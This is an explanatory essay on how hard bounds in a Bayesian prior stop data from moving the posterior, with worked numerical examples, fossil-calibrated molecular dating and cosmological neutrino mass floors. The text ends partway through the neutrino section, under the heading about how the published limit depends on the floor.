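# Whether data can move a Bayesian posterior past a hard bound set by the prior

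## Why no data can raise a probability from zero

Bayesian inference is a way of revising beliefs using data. It starts with a probability distribution over an unknown quantity, such as the age of a group of species or the mass of a particle, and uses Bayes' theorem to update that distribution with the data. Statisticians, physicists and biologists use the method routinely. People who forecast technology, including artificial intelligence, also use it, sometimes with explicit distributions and sometimes informally.

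A prior often has a hard bound, a floor or ceiling beyond which it gives every value a probability of exactly zero. A soft bound leaves a small but positive probability on the far side. Some hard bounds come from logic (a proportion cannot exceed 1), some from physics, and many from someone's rough sense of what is plausible. If the data later point to a value beyond a hard bound, no amount of data will move the posterior past it. The calculation will normally still run without an error and return a precise-looking answer.

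### The rule and its proof

The distribution before the data is the prior, and the distribution after them is the posterior. The likelihood, which links them, is how probable the observed data are under each possible value of the unknown quantity. With θ (theta) for that quantity, Bayes' theorem reads:

posterior of θ = (prior of θ × likelihood of θ) / evidence

The evidence is the probability the person gave to these data before seeing them, which is the average of the likelihood over the prior. Dividing by it makes the posterior sum to one.

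Suppose somebody rolls a hidden die and calls out the results. A listener is sure the die has either four or six sides and considers the two equally likely. The first roll is a 4. A four-sided die produces a 4 one time in four and a six-sided die one time in six, so the posterior is 60% for four sides and 40% for six. A twenty-sided die would also produce a 4 one time in twenty, but the listener gave it a prior of zero, and multiplying zero by one in twenty leaves its posterior at zero. If the next roll is a 5, that rules out the four-sided die, and the listener becomes certain the die has six sides.

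The general proof is no harder. Let A be any set of values with prior probability zero, and let D be the data, with P(D) greater than zero. Then:

P(A and D) ≤ P(A) = 0

P(A | D) = P(A and D) / P(D) = 0

If A has a prior probability of zero, "A and D" also has probability zero, because it cannot be more probable than A alone. The posterior is that zero divided by P(D), so it is zero for any data with P(D) above zero, whatever their quantity or quality. Updating in stages gives the same result. *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2006), which shows banks how to combine expert opinion with records of losses, notes that the posterior after each observation can serve as the prior for the next. If the first prior is zero, every later one is too. The same argument applied to "not A" shows that no data can lower a probability of 1.

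The update requires the evidence, P(D), to be positive. If the listener hears "13", the evidence is zero, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and no posterior exists. More generally, *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) defines the posterior only up to sets of data that had probability zero under the prior, and warns that such data may have positive probability in reality. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) adopts the convention that 0/0 equals 0, which keeps the expression defined but gives every set of values a "posterior" of zero, including the permitted ones. On a continuous scale every exact reading has probability zero, so statisticians use densities instead. The textbook update then requires the evidence to be finite, positive and continuous at the observed value, as *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov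 Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) sets out. Data that are impossible under the model therefore don't raise the probability of the excluded values. They show that something in the model is wrong but give no new distribution to replace it.

Data can move the posterior anywhere within the prior's support, but not outside it. The support is the set of values around which every interval, however small, has positive prior probability. *Criteria for posterior consistency and convergence at a rate* (Kleijn and Zhao, 2017) uses the same definition with neighbourhoods in place of intervals.

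### A ceiling at 10

Suppose an analyst believes that a quantity lies between 0 and 10, with no part of the range more likely than another, so the prior is uniform on that range. Each measurement has a normal (bell-shaped) error with a standard deviation of 4. The sample mean is 12 and stays there however many measurements follow.

With n measurements the sample mean has a standard error of 4/√n, which is 1 after 16 measurements and 0.1 after 1,600. Had the analyst used a very wide uniform prior, the posterior would be a normal distribution centred on 12 with that standard error as its standard deviation. To get the posterior under the narrow prior, cut this wide posterior at the bounds and rescale what is left so that it sums to one. The operation is truncation. Marchand and Strawderman (2018), in *On Bayesian credible sets in restricted parameter space problems and lower bounds*, derive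 the formula for a quantity with a floor at zero, and it has the same form for any permitted set S:

P(A | D) under the bounded prior = P(A | D) / P(S | D), both under the wide prior, for any A inside S

Inside S, the bounded prior equals the wide prior times a constant, and outside S it is zero. The constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' theorem, so it cancels.

After 16 measurements, the wide posterior has only 2.3% of its probability below 10, which is two standard errors below its centre. Truncation discards the other 97.7% and multiplies the remainder by 44, giving a posterior mean of about 9.63 and a standard deviation of 0.34. After 1,600 measurements, the share below 10 is roughly 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹. After rescaling, the mean is about 9.995 and the standard deviation 0.005. The analyst can report with 95% probability that the value lies between 8.95 and 10 in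 the first case, and between 9.985 and 10 in the second. If the measurements are sound, the value is 12, so a hundred times as much data has made the analyst far more confident but only slightly more accurate.

This crowding against the bound is called pile-up. The term can be slightly misleading, because truncation raises the probability density at every permitted value by the same factor rather than heaping the excluded probability at the edge. The values near 10 end up with nearly all the probability because the likelihood was already highest there.

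A bound can distort an estimate even when the best-fitting value lies inside it. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Computational and statistical issues with uniform interval priors* (2017), restricts a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to the interval from −1 to 2. The mean moves to 0.23 and the standard deviation falls to 0.73. A later worked example, *Interval constraints affect posterior means*, puts a floor at 0 under a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. This removes the roughly 16% of the probability below 0 and moves the mean from 1.0 to 1.3. Both posts trace the use of such bounds to habits from maximum likelihood, which reports only the single best-fitting value and so is unaffected by an interval that contains it. A posterior mean depends on the whole distribution, so removing one tail shifts it.

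Marchand and Strawderman's main result bears on when such truncation is safe. They show that if the prior is flat above a floor and the errors are symmetric and single-peaked, standard 95% Bayesian intervals contain the true value in more than 90% of repeated samples, for any true value above the floor. If the true value is below the floor, the intervals never contain it.

### Why the posterior settles at the edge

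The Bernstein–von Mises theorem is the basis for the common saying that enough data will swamp any prior. Under the theorem, the posterior in a well-behaved problem comes to depend on the data alone. Bochkina and Green (2014), in *The Bernstein-von Mises Theorem and Nonregular Models*, point out that one of its key assumptions is that the true value lies in the interior of the permitted range. In the example, the true value is outside the range altogether, so a different body of theory applies.

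In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) asked where a posterior goes in large samples if the model is wrong. He showed that, under certain conditions, it ends up inside a set he called the asymptotic carrier, which depends on the model, the true distribution of the data, and the values the prior permits. Kleijn and van der Vaart later proved for a much wider class of models that the posterior concentrates near the permitted value with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence measures how much worse a candidate distribution predicts the data than the true distribution does. It is the average, over data from the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true density to the candidate's density.

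For normal measurements with a standard deviation of 4 and a true value of 12, the divergence of a candidate θ is (12 − θ)²/32. It is 0.281 at 9 and 0.125 at 10, the lowest in the permitted range. After n measurements with a mean of 12, the likelihood at 10 exceeds the likelihood at 9 by a factor of e to the power 5n/32, which is about 12 after 16 measurements and about 22,000 after 64. Because the prior excludes 12, more data only strengthen the support for 10 over the other permitted values.

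Berk also found that the asymptotic carrier can contain more than one point, and that the posterior need not converge. Suppose the prior permits values from 0 to 10 and from 14 to 20, but none in between. The true value of 12 is then equally far from 10 and 14. Chance fluctuations in the sample mean determine which of the two is more probable, and because those fluctuations add up like a random walk, the posterior can swing from near-certainty of one to near-certainty of the other and back. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior does converge to a single point, and shows that exponential models, which include the normal measurements here, are well behaved.

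A closest permitted value need not exist. If the prior permits only values strictly below 10, then 9.99 fits better than 9.9, 9.999 fits better still, and so on without end. The posterior still concentrates towards 10. Mildner (2026), in *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces*, proves convergence results that cover this case, as well as dependent observations and priors whose support misses the best hypotheses. Mildner also gives a counterexample to a convergence-rate theorem that Shalizi published in 2009, so applications of that theorem need checking.

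The posterior also piles up against the bound unusually fast. An ordinary posterior narrows in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundredfold increase in data makes it ten times narrower. In the example, the same increase cut the standard deviation from 0.34 to 0.005, a factor of nearly seventy. For large n, the mean is about 8/n below the bound. Bochkina and Green prove that this faster rate, 1/n, arises when the true value is exactly on the boundary and the likelihood still slopes there. Their motivating case is a medical scan in which the concentration of a radioactive tracer cannot be negative and may well be zero in some parts of the image. Where it is zero, the narrow posterior is right. A posterior concentrated at its bound can therefore mean that the true value is at the bound or beyond it, and the posterior's shape alone does not always show which.

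### A little probability beyond the bound

Now let the analyst keep 99% of the prior uniform on 0 to 10 and spread the remaining 1% uniformly over 10 to 20. The density is 0.099 per unit below the old ceiling and 0.001 above it. After 16 measurements the likelihood has 2.3% of its weight below 10 and 97.7% above, so the odds in favour of a value above 10 are:

(0.001 × 0.977) / (0.099 × 0.0228) ≈ 0.43

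The probability of a value above 10 rises from 1% to about 30%. After 64 measurements, the standard error is 0.5 and the weight below 10 has shrunk to 0.003%, so the probability rises to 99.7%.

A prior that puts much less probability above 10 only delays this. With one part in a million spread over 10 to 20, the probability of a value above 10 is about 3% after 64 measurements and 99.9% after 144. The delay is modest because the evidence compounds, with each measurement raising the odds of a value near 12 over a value near 10 by about 13% on average. Cutting the prior probability above 10 by a factor of ten thousand, from 1% to one in a million, therefore adds only about seventy measurements. If it is cut to zero, no number of measurements is enough. This difference accounts for much of the appeal of Cromwell's rule, Dennis Lindley's advice to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for what logic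 settles.

The softer prior changes the result little when the ceiling was about right. If the sample mean had been 9 after 16 measurements, the version with 1% outside would have given values above 10 a posterior probability of about 0.2%. However, the softened prior still has a hard bound, now at 20, and if the true value were 25, the posterior would pile up there. And if values above 10 really are impossible, so that the sample mean of 12 reflects a faulty instrument, the softened prior will make the analyst nearly certain of something impossible.

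### Points, intervals and thin tails

Every continuous prior gives probability zero to each exact value, including 12, but this does no harm. The analyst wants to know whether the quantity is near 12, and any interval around 12 has positive probability as long as 12 is in the support. Even a density that falls to zero at the true value is harmless. Suppose the prior density near 12 is proportional to (θ − 12)², so that it is zero at 12. After 1,600 measurements with a mean of 12, the posterior has two peaks, at about 11.86 and 12.14, and more data bring both closer to 12. Bochkina and Green also allow a prior density of zero at the boundary and still find that the posterior converges on a true value there. Zero probability over a whole interval around the true value is harmful, because it leaves no positive probability nearby for the data to raise.

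Claims about an exact value are an exception. Someone who asks whether a coin is perfectly fair, rather than nearly fair, must assign positive prior probability to a heads probability of exactly one half. A purely continuous prior gives that value zero probability, and no data can raise it.

A common replacement for an interval is a normal prior, which has no bounds. *Strict or nonsensical parameter bounds*, in the manual for the widely used Bayesian computation program Stan, recommends this replacement unless the limit is logical or physical. For a quantity that would otherwise be confined to the range from 0 to 1, it suggests a normal prior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. This puts about a third of the prior probability outside the old interval, so the data can easily outweigh the prior. In the comments under the 2017 post, the statistician Radford Neal argues that a uniform prior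 is right for someone who truly believes in the interval, and that the puzzle is why people use it when they don't. Gelman replies that he has no problem with a uniform prior where it is reasonable, but that he too would prefer a normal one when there is no logical or physical limit.

How soft a normal prior is depends on its width. Shevchenko and Wüthrich give the posterior mean as a weighted average of the sample mean and the prior mean, in which the sample mean has weight:

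w = n / (n + σ²/σ₀²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of a measurement and σ₀ that of the prior. The prior has the same weight in the posterior mean as σ²/σ₀² measurements. In this example, σ is 4 and the measurements average 12. A prior with mean 5 and standard deviation 2.5 puts 2.3% of its probability above 10. It has the weight of fewer than three measurements, so the posterior mean reaches 11.0 after 16 measurements. A prior with mean 5 and standard deviation 1 puts only about 3 parts in 10 million above 10. It has the weight of 16 measurements, so the posterior mean is 8.5 after 16 measurements and 10.6 after 64.

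| Measurements | Uniform 0–10: posterior mean | 1% on 10–20: probability above 10 | One in a million on 10–20: probability above 10 | Normal prior, mean 5, s.d. 1: posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.63 | 30% | 0.004% | 8.5 |
| 64 | 9.89 | 99.7% | 3% | 10.6 |
| 144 | 9.95 | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 11.3 |
| 1,600 | 9.995 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 11.9 |

The posterior has a mean of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the prior mean of 5 and the sample mean of 12 both lie almost five standard deviations away. The analyst is therefore confident of a number that neither the prior nor the data favoured. The standard deviation does not reflect this conflict, because in Shevchenko and Wüthrich's formula the posterior variance depends on the number of measurements and not on their values, and would be the same if the sample mean had been 5.

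With a thin-tailed prior, moving the estimate can take a great deal of data. If the prior's standard deviation is reduced to 0.1, the prior carries as much weight as 1,600 measurements. The analyst then needs 4,000 measurements to bring the estimate up to 10 and about 110,000 to bring it to 11.9. The prior probability of a value above 10 is about 10⁻⁵⁴⁵, which is positive but smaller than the smallest positive number that standard double-precision arithmetic can store. A program that multiplies raw probabilities instead of adding their logarithms will round it to zero, turning the soft bound into a hard one. With a heavier-tailed prior, such as Student's t, the estimate moves toward conflicting data much sooner. But according to the 2017 post, the long tails can strongly affect the result when the data are weak.

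### Where a bound can sit

So far the ceiling has been in the prior on a parameter, where anyone who reads the prior can find it. It can also be in the model's equations. Suppose the analyst writes the quantity as 10 × s, where s is a share between 0 and 1. Under every prior on s, the quantity is at most 10. Moving 1% of the prior elsewhere does not make 12 possible, because no permitted s produces it, so the analyst has to change the equation.

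The description of random error is part of those equations, and Kleijn and Zhao show how it can impose a bound that goes unnoticed. In their example, a statistician models an outcome as a non-negative function of some input plus an error, and believes that the errors are always positive. In fact a small fraction are negative. Eventually a negative error coincides with a small value of the function, and the outcome falls below zero. Every version of the model with nonzero prior probability rules that out, so the likelihood is zero for all of them and the posterior is undefined. They add that finance has many such cases, as when an analyst assumes the return on a hedged position or a bond has a floor because the model of the downside is too simple. The failure here is at least visible, unlike in the 0-to-10 example, where the normal errors can produce any reading, so the evidence is never zero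 and the update always yields a posterior.

An error in the model's equations can also make the data conflict with a sensible bound. In the same comment thread, Gelman gives the example of the effect of price on sales. Raising a price should reduce sales, so it seems natural to forbid a positive coefficient. But more expensive goods are often better, so if the model leaves out quality, the data may favour a positive coefficient. Relaxing the bound would let the estimate follow the data, but the estimate would no longer measure the effect of price.

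Finally, the instrument may have a limit. Let the true value be 12 and the random variation as before, but let the meter show 10 for anything above 10. About 69% of the readings will then be exactly 10, and the readings will average about 9.2. An analyst who treats them as ordinary measurements will settle near 9.2, even with a prior that runs to 20, and the posterior will not pile up against any bound. The prior gives values above 10 positive probability, so the fault is in the likelihood, which treats a reading of 10 as evidence for values around 10 when it shows only that the signal was at least 10. An analyst who knows about the cut-off can include it in the likelihood and recover 12 from the share of readings at 10, provided that the error is normal with a standard deviation of 4. If the meter had no random error, every reading would be 10, all values from 10 upwards would fit equally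 well, and the data would not change the relative probabilities of 12 and 19.

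## Dating species: hard and soft limits from fossils

Two species that share an ancestor have accumulated separate changes in their DNA since they split. If the changes build up at a steady rate, the number of differences shows how long ago they split. Zuckerkandl and Pauling proposed this idea, called the molecular clock, in the early 1960s. Biologists now usually estimate these dates with a Bayesian analysis, in which the DNA supplies the likelihood and fossils supply minimum and maximum ages for the prior. A wrong fossil age can then have the same effect as the ceiling at 10 in the earlier example, and biologists disagree about how hard these limits should be.

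### What DNA can date without fossils

Comparing two DNA sequences gives a genetic distance, the average number of changes per site since the lineages split. This distance is the product of rate and time, and the review *Phylogenetic Analyses* explains that only the product can be estimated directly. If each lineage has changed at 10% of its sites, the split could be 100 million years old at a rate of 0.1% per million years, or 50 million years old at twice that rate.

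An example in the Journal of Systematics and Evolution (2013) shows why sequence data alone can't separate rate from time. It uses two sequences of 100 sites that differ at 55 of them. Under the Jukes–Cantor model, the simplest model of DNA change, this implies a distance of about 0.99 changes per site, which is more than 0.55 because some sites have changed more than once. With more sequence data, the posterior for rate and time narrows to a curve along which their product is constant, but never to a single point.

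If the rate at which DNA changes is constant, DNA gives the ratios between ages. When the genetic distance across one split is half the distance across another, the first split is half as old. If fossils put the older split between 60 and 80 million years ago, a range called a calibration, the younger one happened between 30 and 40 million years ago. Sequencing more DNA makes the ratio more precise, but it can't narrow the range of 30 to 40 million.

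In 2007, Bruce Rannala and Ziheng Yang analysed clocks whose rate varies between lineages. According to *Species Divergence Time Inference*, Rannala's overview of his own papers, they found that as the amount of sequence data approaches infinity, the uncertainty in the fossil calibrations determines the width of the posterior interval. Dos Reis and Yang report in *The unbearable uncertainty of Bayesian divergence time estimation* (2013) that the square of the width approaches its limit at the rate 1/n, where n is the length of the sequence. Suppose the interval is 20 million years wide with 1,000 sites and its limit is 10 million. It will be about 11.4 million years wide with 10,000 sites and about 10.1 million with 100,000, so most of the narrowing happens by 10,000 sites.

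If the fossils are right, an interval that stops narrowing at a width of 10 million years still contains the true age, and the biologist can infer from it that better fossils would help more than further sequencing. When the posterior piles up against a wrong hard bound, however, the interval keeps narrowing around the wrong age.

### Soft bounds, and how far they move

In 2006, Yang and Rannala proposed replacing hard bounds on fossil ages with soft ones. MCMCTree, the program that uses their method, by default puts 2.5% of the probability beyond each limit. Yang and Rannala compared the two kinds of bound on real and simulated sequences, assuming a constant clock rate. Rannala reports that the sequences could correct a poor calibration with soft bounds but not with hard ones, and that soft bounds made the error estimates more reliable. Soft bounds also removed the need for unrealistically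 high maximum ages. Biologists who have to choose a hard maximum tend to set it very high for safety, and it then does little to constrain the estimate.

A small example shows how the correction works and where it stops. Suppose one split is 70 million years old, another is 35 million, and there is enough DNA to fix the ratio of their ages at exactly one half. Fossils correctly place the older split between 66 and 76 million years ago, but wrongly place the younger one between 20 and 32 million. Nothing else is known about the rate at which the DNA changes.

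With hard bounds, no pair of permitted ages has the right ratio. The closest pair is 66 and 32, and the posterior concentrates on it as the sequences get longer. If each limit instead has a 2.5% tail that falls off exponentially and joins the flat part of the prior without a jump, the estimate for the younger split moves past its incorrect upper limit and settles at about 33.

| | Older split (million years) | Younger split (million years) |
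|---|---|---|
| True age | 70 | 35 |
| Fossil limits | 66–76 | 20–32 |
| Posterior with hard bounds | 66, narrowing to a point | 32, narrowing to a point |
| 95% posterior interval with soft bounds | 64.8–68.0 | 32.4–34.0 |
| The same, without the wrong fossil | 66–76 | 33–38 |

With soft bounds, both estimates improve but still miss the true ages. The prior for the older split is flat between 66 and 76, so it gives 70 no more weight than 66. The tail above the false ceiling falls steeply and pulls the estimate down to roughly the lowest age that the other fossil allows. Another sound fossil with a similar range and a floor at 69 would raise the estimate for the older split to about 69. So a soft bound lets the data override a bad fossil, but with tails this thin, the data need support from other fossils.

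Adding the wrong fossil also narrowed the interval for the older split to about a third of its width with the good fossil alone. Dos Reis and Yang warn that conflicting or erroneous calibrations can make intervals too narrow in this way, and Rannala recommends that biologists investigate any suspiciously narrow posterior.

### Using the posterior to test a fossil

If soft bounds let the posterior move away from the prior, that movement can be used to test a calibration. Sanders and Lee (2007), in *Evaluating molecular clock calibrations using Bayesian analyses with soft and hard bounds*, tested two dates that other researchers had proposed as standard calibrations for vertebrates. They analysed many candidate calibrations together and checked whether each posterior stayed close to its prior. The date of about 247 million years ago for the split between birds and crocodiles appeared accurate,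 but they judged the date of about 255 million years ago for the split between birds and lizards to be substantially too recent.

The fossil record has since supported them on the second date. Marjanović (2021), in *The Making of Calibration Sausage Exemplified by Recalibrating the Transcriptomic Timetree*, checked the 30 calibrations behind a dated tree of 100 jawed vertebrates. He gives a minimum age of 263 million years for the split between turtles and the line that led to birds and crocodiles. The bird–lizard split came earlier, so it must be at least that old. The tree he checked had set a maximum of 257 million years for the bird–lizard split, which was too young.

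Sanders and Lee say that the test depends on most of the calibrations being reliable, the model being appropriate and the data being informative. Warnock, Parham and colleagues (2015), in *Calibration uncertainty in molecular dating analyses*, examined three related methods, which keep the calibrations that agree with one another and reject the rest. They compared the results with a direct re-examination of turtle fossils. A calibration that made softshell turtles at least 100 million years old passed two of the methods, and the third chose it as the best. The evolutionary position of the fossil behind it had never been tested, and the re-examination cut the minimum to 17.3 million years. The methods also rejected some accurate calibrations. Agreement among calibrations is weak evidence of their accuracy if several are wrong in the same direction.

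The same difficulty with soft bounds arose in a dispute over placental mammals, the group that includes mice, whales and humans. Fossils show a burst of new placental lineages just after the mass extinction 66 million years ago, while most molecular studies date the burst 10 to 20 million years earlier. Phillips and Fruciano (2018), in *The soft explosive model of placental mammal evolution*, defend the later date against a group led by Springer. Using 40 calibrations, they put the midpoint of the burst at 64.5 million years ago. When they replaced four minimum and three maximum ages with those of Springer's group, the midpoint moved to 72.2 million. The new maximum ages alone moved it only to 65.3 million, so most of the shift required the new minimum ages.

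With the replacement calibrations, some posterior intervals fell entirely outside the specified soft bounds under one or the other of two clock models. The groups affected were primates, rodents, rabbits and their relatives, and the lorisiforms (lorises and bushbabies). The lorisiform minimum came from *Saharagalago*, which is known from two molars about 38 million years old. The posterior age was far younger, and the analysis had to slow the group's rate of DNA change by a factor of 4.69 to accommodate the calibration. Phillips and Fruciano conclude that *Saharagalago* probably lies outside the lorisiforms, as two other analyses had found, and they judge the other three minimum ages poorly supported too. They say Springer's group preferred to give such minimum ages 100% prior probability. A hard minimum would have hidden the conflict between the lorisiform calibration and the data by keeping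 the date at 38 million years or more.

When a posterior falls outside its soft bounds, however, the clock model may be wrong rather than the fossil calibration, as Phillips and Fruciano's own simulations show. They created artificial DNA on a tree of known age, centred every calibration on the true age, and slowed the rate of change fivefold in two groups to imitate whales and sea cows. The program then dated 66-million-year-old splits to 80.5 million years on average, and an 80-million-year-old split to 107.9 million. The 95% intervals excluded the true age in each case. All the calibrations were correct and soft, and the error came from the model of how rates vary. The independent doubts about those two molars are therefore very important to the lorisiform case.

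### Can a minimum age be soft?

A fossil gives a reliable minimum age for a split if it truly descends from that split, according to a tutorial from Evomics (2011), because the split must have happened before its descendants lived. Marjanović therefore finds it odd that the tree he re-examined was dated using only soft limits. The software used to date it puts 5% of the probability outside a single limit, or 2.5% outside each limit of a pair. But he points out that the probability of a group being younger than its oldest member is zero, regardless of the DNA data.

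He ran a nearly identical set of calibrations twice, once with all bounds soft and once with all bounds hard. The results were broadly similar, but most dates came out younger with soft bounds, usually by a negligible amount but by up to 20 million years. The mean ages of some groups fell below their minimum ages, which is impossible if the fossils are what they seem to be. Springer's group criticized an earlier tree by Phillips for the same problem, counting 61 of its 136 splits as younger than the first fossils. Phillips and Fruciano reply that most of these splits were in groups of large, long-lived animals that Phillips had deliberately left uncalibrated at that stage, and that nearly all the other conflicts disappear once the comparison allows for uncertainty in the dates and the fossils.

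The usual defence of a soft minimum is that the fossil may have been misdated or assigned to the wrong group. A group must be at least as old as its members, but whether a particular fossil is a member depends on evidence. That evidence often changes, as Marjanović's own revisions show. He lowered eight of the published minimum ages by more than 15 million years, and the one for the split between teleost fishes and the line of gars and bowfins by 96 million. Used as hard bounds, the old minimums could have excluded the true ages.

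Marjanović accepts that such errors occur but argues that a soft minimum is the wrong remedy. Errors in dating a fossil are now rarely large enough to justify one, and he found only one case among the 30 calibrations, a bird fossil about 70 million years old, give or take a million. When the doubt is about which group a fossil belongs to, the alternative fossils are often tens of millions of years apart, and a thin tail below the oldest one does not represent that doubt. He tried soft minimum ages for this purpose in a first draft and agrees with the reviewer who called the attempt incoherent.

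A calculation supports Marjanović's point about the shape of the tail. With a fossil 40 million years old, a maximum age of 60 million, 2.5% of the probability beyond each limit and exponential tails as before, the prior density at 30 million years is about six billionths of the density just above 40 million. But the reason for a soft minimum may be a 10% chance, say, that the fossil belongs to another group, in which case the next-oldest fossil sets the minimum at 25 million. A prior that mixes the two possibilities, with each spread evenly from its minimum up to 60 million, has a density at 30 million of about 6% of the density above 40 million. Each possibility has a hard minimum, as Marjanović wants, and the DNA can still count against the older fossil. This approach requires an estimate of the probability that the fossil is in the right group, which the default of 2.5% does not provide.

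### Why maximum ages are weaker

Because no fossil can show that a group did not yet exist, a maximum age rests on the absence of older fossils, which Marjanović regards as evidence, though in most cases quite weak. He still uses maximum ages, because without them the estimates can drift far above the minimum ages. He sets one only where palaeontologists could reasonably expect to have found the group if it had been there, given how well fossils of that period and region survive and how hard people have looked. Phillips and Fruciano apply a similar test, going back to a well-sampled set of fossils that comes from a region where the group might have originated and contains its relatives or ecological equivalents but no members of the group itself.

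Phillips and Fruciano, like Marjanović, object to taking the maximum age from a single fossil, such as the oldest doubtful member of the group. They found that another team had defined 16 of 19 maximum ages by the presence of an early relative. The age of such a relative is weak evidence of when the group itself began. Marjanović's approach often gives much wider ranges. For the split between alligators and caimans, the published limits were 66 and 75 million years, and his are 65 and 200 million.

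Careful researchers also disagree most about maximum ages. Marjanović sets a maximum of 72 million years for placental mammals as a whole. Phillips and Fruciano put the group's origin at about 76 to 81 million years ago, although they date its main burst of diversification to a few million years after Marjanović's maximum. A hard maximum of 72 million years would exclude their entire range for the origin before the analysis began. Marjanović expects most maximum ages to be soft, but he makes some hard where he finds the absence of fossils too difficult to explain away, and he admits that the choice is subjective.

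Many analyses therefore treat the two limits differently. Warnock and colleagues used hard minimum ages and left 2.5% of the probability beyond the maximum ages. The simulation study *Testing the molecular clock using mechanistic models of fossil preservation* left 0.1% below the minimum and 2.5% above the maximum. In *Comparison of different strategies for using fossil calibrations*, Barba-Montoya, dos Reis and Yang (2017) used 1% and 5%.

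### What the software does with the limits

The choice of program can determine whether a fossil bound is hard or soft, even if the biologist makes no deliberate choice between them. Barba-Montoya and colleagues describe the bounds as soft in MCMCTree but hard in two other widely used programs, BEAST2 and MrBayes. BEAST2 has since gained an alternative, a distribution that Bouckaert (2021) describes. It follows a lognormal curve through the middle 95% of its probability. Outside that range, it subtracts a penalty from the log density in proportion to the distance from the range, so the density falls exponentially instead of dropping to zero.

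The programs also change the prior that the biologist enters. An ancestor must be older than its descendants, so they exclude any combination of ages that breaks this order. In one example from Barba-Montoya and colleagues, the oldest and youngest splits in a small tree both have a uniform prior from 10 to 100 million years, with a mean of 55 million. After this truncation, the means are 70 million for the older split and 40 million for the younger. If the two splits between them get the same prior, the means move further apart, to 82 and 28 million. Rannala (2016) points out the same effect in *Conceptual issues in Bayesian divergence time estimation*. Barba-Montoya and colleagues recommend first running the program without DNA data to see what prior it actually uses.

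Biologists still set fossil priors by hand. *Phylogenetic Reassessment of Murinae Inferred from the Mitogenome*, a July 2025 study of rats and mice, dated its tree in BEAST with lognormal priors on four splits. A lognormal prior has no maximum age, and if the biologist shifts it to start at a fossil's age, that age becomes a hard minimum. This suits fossil evidence well, since a fossil supports a minimum age more firmly than a maximum, as long as it is in the right group.

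*The Fossilized Birth-Death Process* (2013) presents another method, which avoids setting a calibration prior by hand for each split. It treats living species and fossils as products of one diversification process, so all the available fossils help to date the tree. Taming the BEAST's *FBD tutorial* teaches the method for BEAST 2.7. The method still requires fossils to be classified correctly. A fossil placed inside a group makes the group at least as old as the fossil, so if a biologist fixes two molars in the wrong branch of the tree, they will set a false minimum age there too.

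## Neutrino mass: data that press against a physical floor

A floor of zero under a particle's mass is much safer than a fossil's minimum age, which can be wrong because somebody put the fossil in the wrong group. Neutrinos are very light particles that come in three types, and cosmologists estimate the sum of their masses from maps of galaxies and from the oldest light in the universe. Yet in recent analyses the posterior has piled up at the lowest mass the prior allows, and a value below zero fits the data best. Since the floor is right, either this is a chance fluctuation or something else in the analysis is wrong.

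### How cosmologists weigh neutrinos

The early universe was full of neutrinos moving at close to the speed of light, and they affected its expansion much as light does. As the universe expanded, they slowed down and began to act as matter. The cosmic microwave background (CMB), light released when the universe was about 380,000 years old, shows how much ordinary and dark matter there was while the neutrinos were still fast. Galaxy surveys measure the total matter billions of years later, including the slowed neutrinos. The difference between the two amounts is the neutrinos' share.

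The surveys measure the total neutrino mass through the expansion of the universe. Sound waves in the early universe made galaxies slightly more likely to end up a certain distance apart, a pattern known as baryon acoustic oscillations (BAO). The apparent size of that distance in different periods shows how the universe has expanded, which depends on how much matter it contains. The largest such survey comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) at Kitt Peak in Arizona. *Constraints on Neutrino Physics from DESI DR2 BAO and DR1 Full Shape* (Elbers, Aviles and colleagues, 2025), the collaboration's analysis of neutrino mass, shows that BAO alone can't constrain the mass, because slow neutrinos and dark matter affect the expansion in the same way. Separating the two requires CMB data as well.

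The neutrinos' share is tiny. Physicists give neutrino masses in electronvolts (eV), and in the units that cosmologists use for density:

neutrino density = sum of the masses / 93.14 eV

Neutrino masses that sum to 0.06 eV give a density of about 0.0006, compared with about 0.14 for all matter. Neutrinos make up about half a percent of the total, so a half-percent error in the density of the other matter could offset their contribution.

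Neutrinos also slow the growth of structure, because they move fast enough to escape small clumps of matter instead of adding to them. If neutrinos make up a fraction f of all matter, they reduce the strength of small-scale clustering by about 8f, or nearly 4% if their masses sum to 0.06 eV. Clumps of matter bend the CMB's light on its way to Earth, an effect called gravitational lensing. A strong lensing signal is therefore evidence against heavy neutrinos.

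These estimates all assume a model of the universe. The standard one, ΛCDM, contains cold dark matter and a cosmological constant (Λ), a form of dark energy whose density never changes.

### Zero or 0.059

The simplest floor is zero. In their main analysis, Elbers and colleagues use a prior that is uniform from 0 to 5 eV.

Laboratory experiments supply a higher floor. Neutrinos change from one type to another as they travel, which physicists call oscillation, and the way they do so depends on the differences between the squares of their masses. Experiments with neutrinos from the Sun, the atmosphere, reactors and accelerators have measured two such differences, 7.49 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.513 × 10⁻³ eV². The sum is smallest if the lightest neutrino has no mass at all, in which case the other two masses are the square roots of those differences:

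0 + √(7.49 × 10⁻⁵) + √(2.513 × 10⁻³) ≈ 0.059 eV

This assumes the "normal ordering", in which the two lightest neutrinos are close together in mass. In the "inverted ordering" the two heaviest are close together, and the minimum is about 0.10 eV. Oscillation experiments have not settled which ordering is right. The measurement error on the 0.059 eV figure is only about 0.0002 eV, so Elbers and colleagues neglect it. The floor also assumes exactly three neutrinos with non-negative masses.

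Cosmological evidence has prevailed over a laboratory measurement of neutrino mass before. In 1980 an experiment reported a mass of about 30 eV for one type of neutrino. An early computer simulation of the universe then showed that neutrinos that heavy would have produced the wrong pattern of galaxies, and later experiments confirmed that the mass was not that large. The oscillation floor is much harder to dismiss, because many experiments of different kinds support it.

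### The published limit depends on the floor

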